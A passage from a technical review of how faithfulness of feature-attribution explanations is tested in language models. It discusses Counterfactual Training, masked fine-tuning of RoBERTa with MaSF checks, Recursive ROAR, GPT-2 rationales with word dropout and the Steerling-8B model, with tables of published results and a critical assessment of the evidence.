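The experimenters fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from each of two datasets, with ten seeds for every setting. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed random tokens from test inputs and measured how much accuracy fell. Some loss is unavoidable because the removed tokens carry information. But if one removal method causes a larger loss than another on the same tokens, it is probably producing inputs less like the training data.

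For standard models, Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the MASK token. The choice matters much less after Counterfactual Training, which reduced the loss of accuracy by as much as 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the removal methods. The theory of random masking predicts this for any stand-in that the model can recognise as a gap. (Slicing out is a partial exception, since it also hides where the gap was.)

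Marginalisation works differently from the other four methods. If z is a possible filling for the gap, it computes

Σ_z p(z | x_S) × f(y | x_S, z)

where x_S is the visible text, p comes from the language model and f is the classifier. With a perfect language model, this is the average that Frye and colleagues trained a copy of the original model to predict. The classifier only ever reads complete texts, so in principle it needs no retraining. However, every masked text requires a language model to write the fillings and a classifier to process each of them. Hase and colleagues left marginalisation out of Counterfactual Training because of this cost.

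Replacing removed words with a language model's predictions also has a weakness when used to explain a classifier's predictions. *Double Trouble* (2021) reports that BERT predicted the removed word correctly about 49% of the time on film reviews and 60 to 65% of the time on two other datasets. If the language model puts the same word back, the classifier's output doesn't change, and the word gets a low importance score however much the classifier relies on it. Counterfactual Training doesn't fix this problem, which affects even an ideal mask-trained model.

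### Scores and rankings after training

For the main comparison, Hase and colleagues again trained with ten random seeds, using six datasets. These were SNLI, SST-2, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia), MultiRC (reading comprehension) and Evidence Inference (reports of medical trials). In tasks that combine a question with a document, they removed words only from the document. Counterfactual Training lowered accuracy on whole texts by 0.7 points on average, which is a small loss if the explanations improve.

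The comparison included LIME, Integrated Gradients and several search methods. A search method tries many sets of tokens on the model and returns the set with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness, rather than scoring each token. Random search draws the sets at random. Parallel Local Search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, starts from ten random sets and repeatedly swaps one token for another, keeping each swap that gives a new best score. Each method had a budget of 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. Controlling the budget matters because many published comparisons leave it out, and some methods keep improving well beyond 1,000 passes.

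Scores were often much worse on the mask-trained models than on the standard ones. In the most extreme case, the comprehensiveness of random search was 24.16 points lower, on a scale where full confidence is 100. The ranking of the methods changed less. On SNLI, the ranking by comprehensiveness barely changed, but LIME rose from seventh to fourth of eight methods by sufficiency, so a user who had ruled it out for poor sufficiency would have had reason to reconsider. Parallel Local Search was best in 21 of the 24 combinations of dataset, measure and kind of model, so a user who wanted only the best-scoring method would usually have made the same choice without retraining.

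Hase and colleagues describe the standard models' scores as inflated. Search methods could inflate scores by selecting masked texts that happen to lower the model's confidence most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing any five words lowers confidence by 0.10 through lost information, and that the strangeness of each masked text adds a random shift, up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The best of 1,000 independent random sets will then show a drop of about 0.36. If training reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, the best set shows a drop of about 0.16. The score has fallen by 0.20 although the words carry the same information. Real sets of words overlap, so their shifts are correlated and the effect would be smaller.

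Comprehensiveness may also fall because a classifier trained on fragments learns to use whatever evidence remains, and so copes better when the important words are missing. The new score would then be correct for the new model, but the old score wouldn't necessarily have been wrong for the old one. The sufficiency scores are stronger evidence of a problem with the standard model. Training on fragments should make a classifier better at classifying from a few words, yet its sufficiency scores were often worse too. This is probably because standard models are overconfident on fragments, like the film-review classifier that was 94.8% sure about the single word "words". Counterfactual Training teaches a model to be uncertain when the visible words don't determine the label.

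Hase and colleagues consider why anyone should prefer these models when their worse scores suggest they are harder to explain. They argue that a high score has little value if it partly reflects the prior and the seed, and that the lower scores are more meaningful because they reflect what the model learned from data.

Each mask-trained model got new explanations, so the two sets of rankings differ in the explanations being tested as well as in the quality of the test. LIME and all the other methods except Integrated Gradients used the attention mask to remove words. After Counterfactual Training, the model has been trained on masked texts like those used both to build these explanations and to test them. LIME may have risen on SNLI because the old test underrated it, because it produces better explanations for the new models, or because the search methods lost more of their inflated scores.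 The rankings alone can't separate these effects.

### Agreement between seeds

If Counterfactual Training reduces the influence of the seed, models trained with different seeds should receive more similar explanations. Hase and colleagues used ten seeds for each setting, and they warn that they can't guarantee the training removes the influence of the seed or the prior. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of explanations across seeds for models trained this way, though there are many for standard models.

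Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, fine-tuned pairs of classifiers that differed only in the starting values of the layers added on top of the pretrained network. They took the top quarter of tokens according to each classifier and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. Identical lists score 100%, and two random lists score about 14%. As a control, they compared a trained classifier with a copy whose added layers had random parameters. They averaged the scores over four datasets and four pretrained models.

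| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 65% means that the two lists share nearly four-fifths of their tokens, so the seed affects the lists but doesn't determine most of their contents. The control is more worrying, because with plain gradients a trained classifier agrees as well with an untrained copy as with another trained classifier. Much of what this method marks as important must therefore come from the pretrained network or from the text, which fits the claim that the model prior shapes explanations. KernelSHAP, which removes tokens, distinguishes the trained classifier from the untrained one much better.

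Other studies found that the random seed affects explanations to varying degrees. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that a new random initialization had a limited effect on importance scores, though the effect was larger for long sentences than for short ones. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models with different seeds and found that agreement also depends on the attribution method, with gradient methods less consistent than the one it proposed. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found that explanations of the same predictions changed with the seed for a French relative of BERT, but not for a simpler, less accurate model.

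Two recent studies used far more seeds. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on tables and images, varying one source of randomness at a time. On tables, the starting parameters generally caused more disagreement about the most important features than did data order or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On images, the sources differed less in how much disagreement they caused. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 text classifiers for each task. When the two classes differed only in whether a sentence contained "John" or "James", explanations hardly varied between seeds. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class,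 the average correlation between seeds' explanations for that class fell to around 0.7.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) comes closest to testing altered training. Its method combines training for robustness with guidance from explanations. Across the five pairs of seeds it reports for two of its networks, the overlap of the top quarter of tokens rose from 0.33–0.44 to 0.41–0.56. So training can make explanations more consistent, but this method differs from Counterfactual Training, and it used attention-based scores, which don't come from removing words.

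Theory gives some reason to expect a similar improvement from random masking. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compared two models that agree on all realistic data. Their Shapley values were almost identical when missing features were filled in with values that fit the visible ones, but could differ greatly when missing features were replaced with a fixed value. An ideal mask-trained model treats masked features as if they had been filled in with values that fit the visible ones. This reason applies to explanations that remove features, but not to gradients, which depend on how the output changes around the whole input. Two networks can give the same output on every masked text and still have different gradients.

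More agreement wouldn't always be an improvement, though, because the seed also affects what a network learns. If one network relies on "superb" and another on "acting", faithful explanations of the two should differ. A useful comparison of seeds would need a task where the evidence is known, such as the sentences that Loncour and colleagues built with and without "John". In a sentence without the name, hiding the word that replaced it should lower an ideal mask-trained model's confidence to about 0.5, since the hidden word might have been "John". Hiding any other word should leave the confidence close to 1. Removal-based explanations of such models would then highlight the replacement word for every seed, whereas the standard models' explanations varied most for this class of sentences.

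## Masked fine-tuning of RoBERTa

In a 2024 ICML paper, Madsen and colleagues tried to fix the two shortcomings they saw in Counterfactual Training: its fixed amounts of masking and its lack of a statistical check. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts masked at any rate from 0 to 100%, then tested statistically whether masked inputs were in-distribution for the model. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model, meaning one trained so that testers can run a deletion test directly on it. The training is meant to let testers find out which attribution methods explain the model well, but it doesn't guarantee that any do.

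Developers are also meant to deploy the masked fine-tuned model, the same one used in the deletion tests. Madsen warns in *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True?* that scores from a retrained copy can give people false confidence in explanations of the model in use. However, developers have to plan for explanations before training, because masked fine-tuning would replace a standard model already in use with a different one.

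### Masking at every rate

The procedure masks half of each batch:

1. Take a batch of labelled texts and leave every other text whole.
2. For each remaining text, draw a masking rate r uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Replace each token of that text with a MASK token with probability r.
4. Update the classifier on the whole batch, using the original labels.
5. After each pass through the training data, measure performance on two copies of the validation set (texts held back from training), one whole and one masked in the same way. At the end, keep the version of the classifier that did best.

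For a text of T tokens, this gives every number of masked tokens the same probability:

P(k tokens masked) = ∫₀¹ C(T, k) rᵏ (1 − r)ᵀ⁻ᵏ dr = 1/(T + 1)

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of T. A masked copy of the seven-word review "The acting in this film is superb" is equally likely to have one, four or all seven words masked. Training therefore includes the lightly masked texts that Counterfactual Training left out.

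Unlike Counterfactual Training, masked fine-tuning doesn't enlarge the batches, but the classifiers needed roughly twice as many passes through the data.

### Whole texts and fully masked texts

The experiments covered 16 datasets, with five random seeds for each of two sizes of RoBERTa (125 and 355 million parameters). The texts ranged from film reviews to medical records, and the training sets contained between 200 and about 549,000 texts.

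The mask-trained classifiers did as well on whole texts, on average, as classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning. Masking every training text, instead of half of them, lowered performance and often stopped the training from converging. Even with half the texts masked, some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, which consist of artificial stories with questions about them. In the worst case, three of the five seeds failed. Madsen and colleagues left the failed runs out of the average, so the comparison covers only runs that converged. They used RoBERTa's default settings throughout and expect that tuning these would help.

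They then masked the texts completely. A classifier given only MASK tokens can't do much better than always choosing the most common class, and it shouldn't do worse. The classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, which is a clear sign that their response to MASK tokens was arbitrary. The mask-trained classifiers did as well as always choosing the most common class.

This check is weaker for the 11 of 16 datasets whose input is a pair of texts, because the experiments masked only the first text. On SNLI, always choosing the most common class scores 34%. But in an earlier experiment in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021), RoBERTa reached 71% with the first sentence fully masked, because the second sentence reveals so much about the label. A classifier could therefore beat the majority-class score on SNLI and still handle the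 masked sentence badly.

### Checking activations with MaSF

Nobody knows how accurate a good classifier should be on partly masked text, so Madsen and colleagues examined the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while making a prediction. They adapted MaSF, a test that Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) developed for image classifiers in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*. MaSF compares the activations for a new input with their distribution on validation data, here validation texts masked as in training.

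The comparison produces p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the input came from the same distribution as the validation data. The name MaSF stands for the three steps, Max, Simes and Fisher:

1. For each activation in each layer, take the highest value over all token positions. Rank this value among those of the validation texts, and give it a low p-value if it is unusually high or unusually low.
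2. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method. Compare the result with the validation texts again to get one p-value per layer.
3. Combine the layers by Fisher's method and compare once more, which gives one p-value for the text.

A last round of Simes's method combines the p-values of all the texts in the test set into one. If that p-value is below 0.05, at least some of the masked texts count as out-of-distribution.

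The combining is necessary because a network has thousands of activations, and some of them will look unusual by chance for any text. For N p-values sorted from lowest to highest, the two methods compute

Simes = the minimum over i of pᵢ × N/i

Fisher = −2 × Σ log pᵢ

Simes's method is good at detecting one very unusual value, and Fisher's is good at detecting many slightly unusual ones. For four independent p-values of 0.01, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, Simes's method gives a combined p-value of 0.04 and Fisher's gives 0.13. If all four are 0.10 instead, Simes's method gives 0.10 and Fisher's gives 0.02.

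Madsen and colleagues ran MaSF separately on the texts masked according to each attribution method. Testing only randomly masked texts would not be enough, because a deletion test masks the words that an explanation picks. There are about 17 trillion ways to mask ten tokens in a text of 100. Any of them could come up in training, but the classifier trains on only a tiny fraction, and a mask that removes every strong sentiment word and nothing else may be unlike all of those.

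With masked fine-tuning, masked texts passed in almost every case. With ordinary fine-tuning, most datasets failed at some masking rates, but BoolQ still passed. RoBERTa's pretraining already includes some MASK tokens, and Madsen and colleagues suspect that BoolQ's 7,542 training texts were too few to undo that part of its training.

A few datasets, including bAbI-2, failed at 100% masking despite masked fine-tuning. These failures may be due more to MaSF than to the classifiers. The stories in bAbI-2 average almost 100 words, so by the formula above only about one in a hundred masked validation texts is completely masked, which gives MaSF few such texts to compare against. Madsen and colleagues discount these failures because performance on fully masked texts was as expected.

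They also acknowledge that passing the test can't prove that the texts are familiar, because familiarity is the null hypothesis, which a statistical test can fail to reject but never confirm. Texts would also pass a test that seldom detects anything, and Haroush and colleagues note that combining many p-values can make detection harder, since the ordinary activations dilute the unusual ones. Because the validation texts mix all masking rates, a text with 10% of its words masked could also pass with activations typical of a text with 60% masked.

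### Recursive ROAR without the retraining

Making masked inputs familiar to the classifier doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier may rely on "great" alone, and a faithful explanation will rank "liked" low. When the tester masks "great", the classifier may fall back on "liked" and keep its prediction, which makes the explanation look wrong.

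Madsen, Meade and colleagues introduced Recursive ROAR in 2021 to handle redundant tokens. It masks the 10% of tokens ranked most important in every text, trains a new classifier on the result, recomputes the importance scores with that classifier, masks another 10%, and repeats until every token is masked. If "great" and "liked" both indicate a positive review, a faithful method should mark "liked" as important once "great" is masked, and the next step then removes it. Madsen, Meade and colleagues tested this on the artificial data with 16 features that Hooker and colleagues had used, taking the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as the ideal deletion order, but ordinary ROAR did not.

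Retraining the classifier after each deletion has two drawbacks. The tester has to retrain about ten times for every combination of dataset and attribution method. The masks can also leak the class, because the attribution scores explain the true label. Suppose that "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews. An attribution method may then mark it as important in positive reviews but not in negative ones. After the deletion, any review that still contains "and" is negative, and the next classifier can learn this. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly at 60% masking, which shouldn't happen when a text only loses information.

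Masked fine-tuning allows the test to keep the recursion without retraining the classifier. The same classifier makes the predictions at every step, so it cannot learn such a code. Because the test is recursive, it uses ten explanations, each for a more heavily masked text than the last, while a user would normally see only the first. Only the first 10% of the deletions depend on that explanation alone.

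The score compares two curves. Let bᵢ be the classifier's accuracy after i steps of random masking, pᵢ its accuracy after i steps of masking by the attribution method, b_I its accuracy when everything is masked, and Δx the step size, here 0.1. (Some datasets use F1 scores instead of accuracy.) Then:

ACU = Σ ½ Δx × ((bᵢ − pᵢ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁))

RACU = ACU / Σ ½ Δx × ((bᵢ − b_I) + (bᵢ₊₁ − b_I))

ACU, the area between the curves, is the average number of points by which the method's curve lies below the random one. RACU divides ACU by the area for a method that would immediately bring accuracy down to the fully masked level. In an invented example with two steps, random masking gives accuracies of 94, 76 and 50%, and an attribution method gives 94, 60 and 50%. The ACU is 8 points and the area for an immediate drop to 50% is 24 points, so the RACU is 33%.

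A method can exceed 100%, though. If its accuracy in the middle were 10% instead of 60%, the RACU would be 138%.

### Nine attribution methods

Madsen and colleagues compared nine attribution methods, six of which use gradients. Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and records how much the output changes. The most elaborate method, a beam search proposed by Zhou and Shah, builds a deletion order one token at a time, keeping the ten candidates with the best deletion scores at each step.

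Several methods come in two versions. The signed version ranks words that support the label first and words that count against it last. The absolute version ignores direction, so both kinds of words can rank high. The table gives the ACU in points for the smaller RoBERTa.

| Attribution method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient (L1 norm) | 12.1 | 28.5 |
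| Input times gradient, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Input times gradient, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search (signed) | 56.4 | 41.1 |

The sign matters more than anything else here. Leave-one-out loses two-thirds of its score on SST-2 when the tester discards the sign of its numbers and changes nothing else. Signed methods have an advantage because they can leave in the words that favour the wrong class. The beam search has a RACU of 187% on SST-2, which, combined with its ACU, implies that accuracy averaged about 80% under random masking and about 25% under the beam search. That is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes of nearly equal size, so the search is leaving texts that push the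 classifier towards the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the masking-based methods (leave-one-out and beam search) are consistently the most faithful. This is clearly true of the signed versions on SST-2, but on bAbI-2, Integrated Gradients does as well as leave-one-out. The claim is false for the absolute versions on at least one dataset, a set of medical records about anemia, where plain gradients score 23.8 and leave-one-out scores 18.9.

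The beam search optimises the same quantity that the deletion test measures, so its high score shows that the search works. Anyone who accepts the test as the definition of faithfulness can use the result as a nearly optimal explanation, as Madsen and colleagues propose. But the search is slow. On bAbI-2 it took almost 21 hours, compared with about two minutes for plain gradients, and they couldn't run it on the four datasets with the longest texts. It is also only approximate, and on BoolQ it scored 21.2, lower than signed leave-one-out at 26.3.

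### Does the training improve the explanations?

Madsen and colleagues claim that masked fine-tuning allows a valid test and also makes the explanations more faithful. Part of the second claim is plausible in theory. When leave-one-out masks a word in the input to a standard model, the change in output includes an arbitrary reaction to the MASK token, and masked fine-tuning should remove most of that reaction.

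But they never measured faithfulness without masked fine-tuning because, by their own argument, the test would be invalid on a standard model. This leaves the claim without a baseline. They offer two indirect comparisons instead.

Leave-one-out and beam search outperform gradients on the deletion test, but this can't settle whether masked training improved the two methods. Both replace words with MASK tokens, as the test does, and the first step of the beam search is the deletion test with one word removed. As in Covert and colleagues' comparison, this match would favour them even if the training had not improved them.

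The other comparison is with the results of Recursive ROAR, which used the same size of RoBERTa. The table gives the RACU in percent.

| Attribution method | SST-2, masked fine-tuning | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Input times gradient, absolute | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
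| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |

Elsewhere, Madsen describes the improvement as often twofold to fivefold. For Integrated Gradients, his example, the improvement varies widely across the eight datasets that both papers cover. The score rose from 12.5% to 52.1% on the anemia records, but only from 35.1% to 35.4% on the IMDB film reviews.

Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect because Recursive ROAR leaks the true label and the classifiers are different. The comparison has other problems too. Retraining lets a classifier adapt to the remaining words, so the same ranking would tend to get a lower score under Recursive ROAR. For SST-2, the older experiment trained on 6,579 sentences and reported F1 scores, while the newer one trained on 53,879 and reported accuracy. So the higher numbers may reflect better explanations, a more favourable test, or both.

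Madsen and colleagues suggest that training on masked texts makes a classifier more robust, and they cite earlier work on images in which gradient explanations behaved better on robust models. The same may well be true of RoBERTa, and a test that involves no deletion could show it. For example, one could insert a rare word that determines the label into some of the training texts, fine-tune one classifier with masking and one without, and count how often each attribution method ranks that word first. Madsen and colleagues object to planted words as a general test of faithfulness, because a classifier may behave differently on ordinary texts. That objection seems less serious than having no baseline at all when the aim is to compare two ways of training.

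### From fine-tuning to pretraining

No independent replication of these results seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest follow-up, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), has the same first author as the earlier paper. It describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues credit the earlier paper with masking during fine-tuning and extend the idea to pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens.

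Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Its training replaces between 0 and 100% of the tokens in a text with MASK tokens, and the model learns to restore the original tokens. A MASK token therefore means "some unknown word" both when the model generates text and when a tester deletes a word. The tester scores a word by replacing it with a MASK token and measuring the change in the model's raw score for the output, which is again the leave-one-out method.

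The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That result doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the model also has a layer that forces much of its computation through labelled concepts.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues count a deletion as valid if the model's training included inputs with that kind of deletion. Masked pretraining alone meets this definition. The RoBERTa experiments also used MaSF to check the particular masks that each attribution method produced, which is a stricter standard.

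## Language models trained with missing words

BERT, RoBERTa and Steerling-8B were trained on text containing MASK tokens. Most models that generate text, such as the GPT and Llama families, are trained on text without them. These models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the tokens before it.

In principle, deletion tests are easy to apply to these models because predicting the next token is a classification task. The classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2), and the true label is the token that comes next in the text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted token's probability when the tester removes the important tokens before it. Each token is a separate prediction and needs its own explanation.

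Removing a token is the difficult part. An autoregressive model usually has no MASK token, and if the tester adds one, nothing in the training data determines how the model responds to it. Deleting the word and closing the gap can leave a normal sentence with a different meaning, as when "the film was not bad" becomes "the film was bad". Because the model chooses among many possible next tokens, a deletion can also move probability from "film" to "movie", and the test then records a large drop although the meaning has hardly changed.

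Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unfamiliar inputs with missing words are to two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. One version was instruction-tuned (trained further to follow users' requests), and the other was fine-tuned as a text classifier. They replaced the most important tokens in film-review sentences and counted a sentence as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. When the replacement was a mask, 93 to 99% of sentences were out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned model, but at most 0.5% were for the classifier. The same threshold counts 1% of the original sentences as out-of-distribution, so the classifier's rate was lower for masked sentences than for whole ones, and the measure probably detects little in that model.

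Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leave Gemma unchanged and use a second language model to fill the gaps with fluent text. They still had to train the second model on texts with 5 to 50% of their tokens masked.

### The smallest sufficient context

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, trained the model that makes the predictions on incomplete texts. Their explanations are rationales. A rationale is the smallest set S of earlier tokens from which the model still predicts the same next token:

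minimise |S| subject to argmax f(y | x_S) = the token predicted from the whole context

For example, GPT-2 needs only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality" in a sentence about a ruling on the death penalty. A context of 40 tokens has about a trillion subsets, so Vafa and colleagues use a greedy search:

1. Start with the token just before the prediction, because a transformer computes its prediction at that position.
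2. Try adding each of the other tokens, and keep the one that most increases the probability of the predicted token.
3. Repeat until the predicted token is the model's first choice.

In the paper's illustration, the rationale for "bark" so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" gives it 0.13 and adding "The" gives it 0.04, so the search adds "loud".

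The stopping rule depends only on which token scores highest. A rationale can pass with a confidence of 0.2 when the whole context gives 0.9, as long as every other token scores below 0.2. The rule also finds words that are enough for the prediction, but the model may not have relied on those words when it had the whole context.

### Word dropout

The search needs a model that makes sensible predictions from incomplete contexts. Vafa and colleagues call this property compatibility, and it is also the target for the ideal mask-trained model, f(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S). In principle, marginalising over the missing tokens using an autoregressive model's own predictions already gives the right answer, but GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible fillings for one missing token and 2.5 billion for two. If visible tokens follow the gap, the calculation must also weight each filling by how well it predicts them.

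Giving the model the incomplete context directly avoids this calculation, but GPT-2 handles such contexts badly. When the only visible token was "the", at any position except the first, its top prediction for the next token was another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it with word dropout:

1. Half of the time, use the whole text.
2. Otherwise, draw the number of visible tokens uniformly between 1 and the length of the text, and choose that many tokens at random.
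3. Block attention to all other tokens in every layer. The visible tokens keep their positions, and the model needs no MASK token.
4. Train the model to predict each next token from the visible tokens before it.

Hase and colleagues describe this as equivalent to their Counterfactual Training with the attention mask. The main difference is the choice of how many tokens to keep. Step 2 avoids the problem EVAL-X had with single-pixel images. Rationales often contain fewer than 10 tokens, and dropping each of GPT-2's 1,024 tokens with probability 0.5 would almost never leave so few.

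Vafa and colleagues tested the effect of word dropout using an artificial language. Each text contains 17 random binary digits, an equals sign and then whichever digit was more common. If only three digits are visible and all are 1, the correct probability that the answer is 1 is about 79%. They trained two small transformers, one with word dropout and one without, that predicted whole texts equally well. On incomplete texts, the model trained with word dropout gave probabilities close to the correct ones, while the other model's probabilities did not reflect the uncertainty caused by the missing digits.

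### GPT-2 with and without the fine-tuning

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 163 million words of web text, which took 15 hours on one GPU. They then explained its predictions on 175 prompts built around pairs of related words. One prompt mentions landing in Japan, contains a digression about a dream, and ends just before the name of the capital. A good rationale for "Tokyo" should contain "Japan" and nothing from the digression.

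The six baselines rank tokens by gradients or by attention (the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens). Each baseline adds tokens in the order it ranks them until the model predicts correctly. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the original GPT-2.

| Method | Average length, fine-tuned | Average length, original | No digression words, fine-tuned | No digression words, original |
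|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 13.1 | 43% | 30% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 19.5 | 2% | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 20.1 | 13% | 3% |
| Gradient norms | 22.5 | 24.8 | 6% | 8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 34.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 38.4 | 12% | 5% |
| Gradient times embedding | 38.0 | 41.1 | 1% | 0% |

Fine-tuning nearly halved the length of the greedy rationales and shortened all the others. But the seven methods rank in the same order by length with or without fine-tuning, so it wouldn't change which method someone chose by that measure. The ranking by digression words did change, with last-layer attention rising from fourth to second.

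Greedy search has an advantage on length because it aims for short rationales. The digression test depends less on that aim, although a short rationale is also less likely to include a stray word by chance. In the comparison between the two models, the original GPT-2 had no extra training, so some of the improvement may come from the additional web text and not from word dropout. A copy fine-tuned on the same text without dropout would have separated the two effects.

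The same control would have measured how much word dropout worsens the model's predictions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 18.3 to 17.1 after the fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues attribute the improvement to the test text, which resembles the fine-tuning text more than GPT-2's original training data. In a German-to-English translation model, word dropout left the translation score unchanged at 34.8.

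Vafa and colleagues also tested the translation model in a setting where the irrelevant words are easier to identify. They joined unrelated sentence pairs, so the translation of one sentence should not depend on the other. Greedy rationales contained an average of 0.12 source words from the wrong sentence, compared with 0.40 for gradient norms, the next best method. However, 9% of greedy rationales contained at least one such word, compared with 6% for gradient norms. They ran this test only on the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped.

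Annotators chose the words they needed to guess the last word of 107 story passages. Greedy rationales overlapped most with these choices, with an F1 score of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for attention over all layers. When each method had chosen only five tokens, attention overlapped more. The baselines find relevant words early but then add many irrelevant ones before the model predicts the right word. Agreement with people is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model may use different words than a person would.

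### Agreement and validity

Vafa and colleagues needed compatibility to make their search work. In the paper on Steerling-8B, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues make a similar requirement part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution must meet two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict what happens when someone changes the input: |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ. Here Δ is the observed change in the model's raw score for the output, Δ̂ is the change that the attribution predicts, and ξ is a tolerance.
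- **Validity.** The model's training included, or explicitly prepared it for, this kind of changed input.

An attribution can meet either the validity or the agreement condition and fail the other. Suppose masking either "great" or "liked" alone lowers the raw score for "positive" by 0.2, but masking both lowers it by 3. The two words' scores add up to a predicted drop of 0.4, which is 2.6 less than the observed drop, so the attribution fails agreement however familiar the masks are to the model. Leave-one-out always meets agreement for a single word, because its score is the observed change, but it fails validity on a model that has never trained with masks.

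Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that autoregressive models have no natural way to represent missing information because they predict text from left to right. The fine-tuned GPT-2 is a counterexample, since it still predicts from left to right but has learned to handle missing words. The difficulty seems to come instead from training on text with no words missing.

Steerling-8B was trained on masked text throughout. Its training divides each text into blocks of 64 tokens and gives each block its own masking rate. The model predicts the masked tokens from the visible ones in the same block and in earlier blocks. Instruction tuning masks users' prompts as well as the answers, so that masked prompts remain similar to the model's training data. The procedure is based on LLaDA, the diffusion model from *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), but LLaDA masks only the answers during instruction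 tuning.

Even so, some test inputs may be unfamiliar. Instruction tuning draws one masking rate for each dialogue, so a lightly masked prompt nearly always comes with a lightly masked answer. When the model begins to answer a user, the prompt is whole and the first block of the answer is all MASK tokens. A deletion test on the first token of the answer also masks a word or two of the prompt. A lightly masked prompt followed by a fully masked block almost never occurs in instruction tuning, although pretraining comes closer because neighbouring blocks have different rates. Such inputs meet the validity condition as defined, but a statistical check like MaSF might still flag them.

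### Costs and benefits at eight billion parameters

Too much masking damaged the model. As the typical masking rate rose from 20% to 80% during pretraining, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues continued training from the final checkpoint for 10 billion tokens with two masking schedules. Drawing masking rates uniformly raised MMLU accuracy from 29.8% to 41.6%, while centring them on 80% lowered it to 28.0%. They then trained with uniformly drawn rates for another 150 billion tokens.

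The finished base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against an average of 57.8% for six open models of similar size. After instruction tuning the gap was wider, at 33.6% against 45.4% for five such models on a different set of six benchmarks. Neither gap shows how much masking itself hurts performance. The experiments with smaller models don't show this either, because the loss estimates for masked and left-to-right models aren't comparable, but they do show that the concept layer does little harm to performance.

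Madsen, Ismail and colleagues also did not measure any benefit for input attribution, since all four of their interpretability measures concern the concept layer. To score input tokens, the system uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the MASK token's internal representation to the real word's. Only the two ends of this path are states that occurred in training. The points between them are blends of MASK and a word, which no training text contained, although the paper describes the whole path as made up of states from training. The paper also reports no value of ξ for these scores, so it is unknown whether they meet the agreement condition.

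### Instruction-tuned autoregressive models

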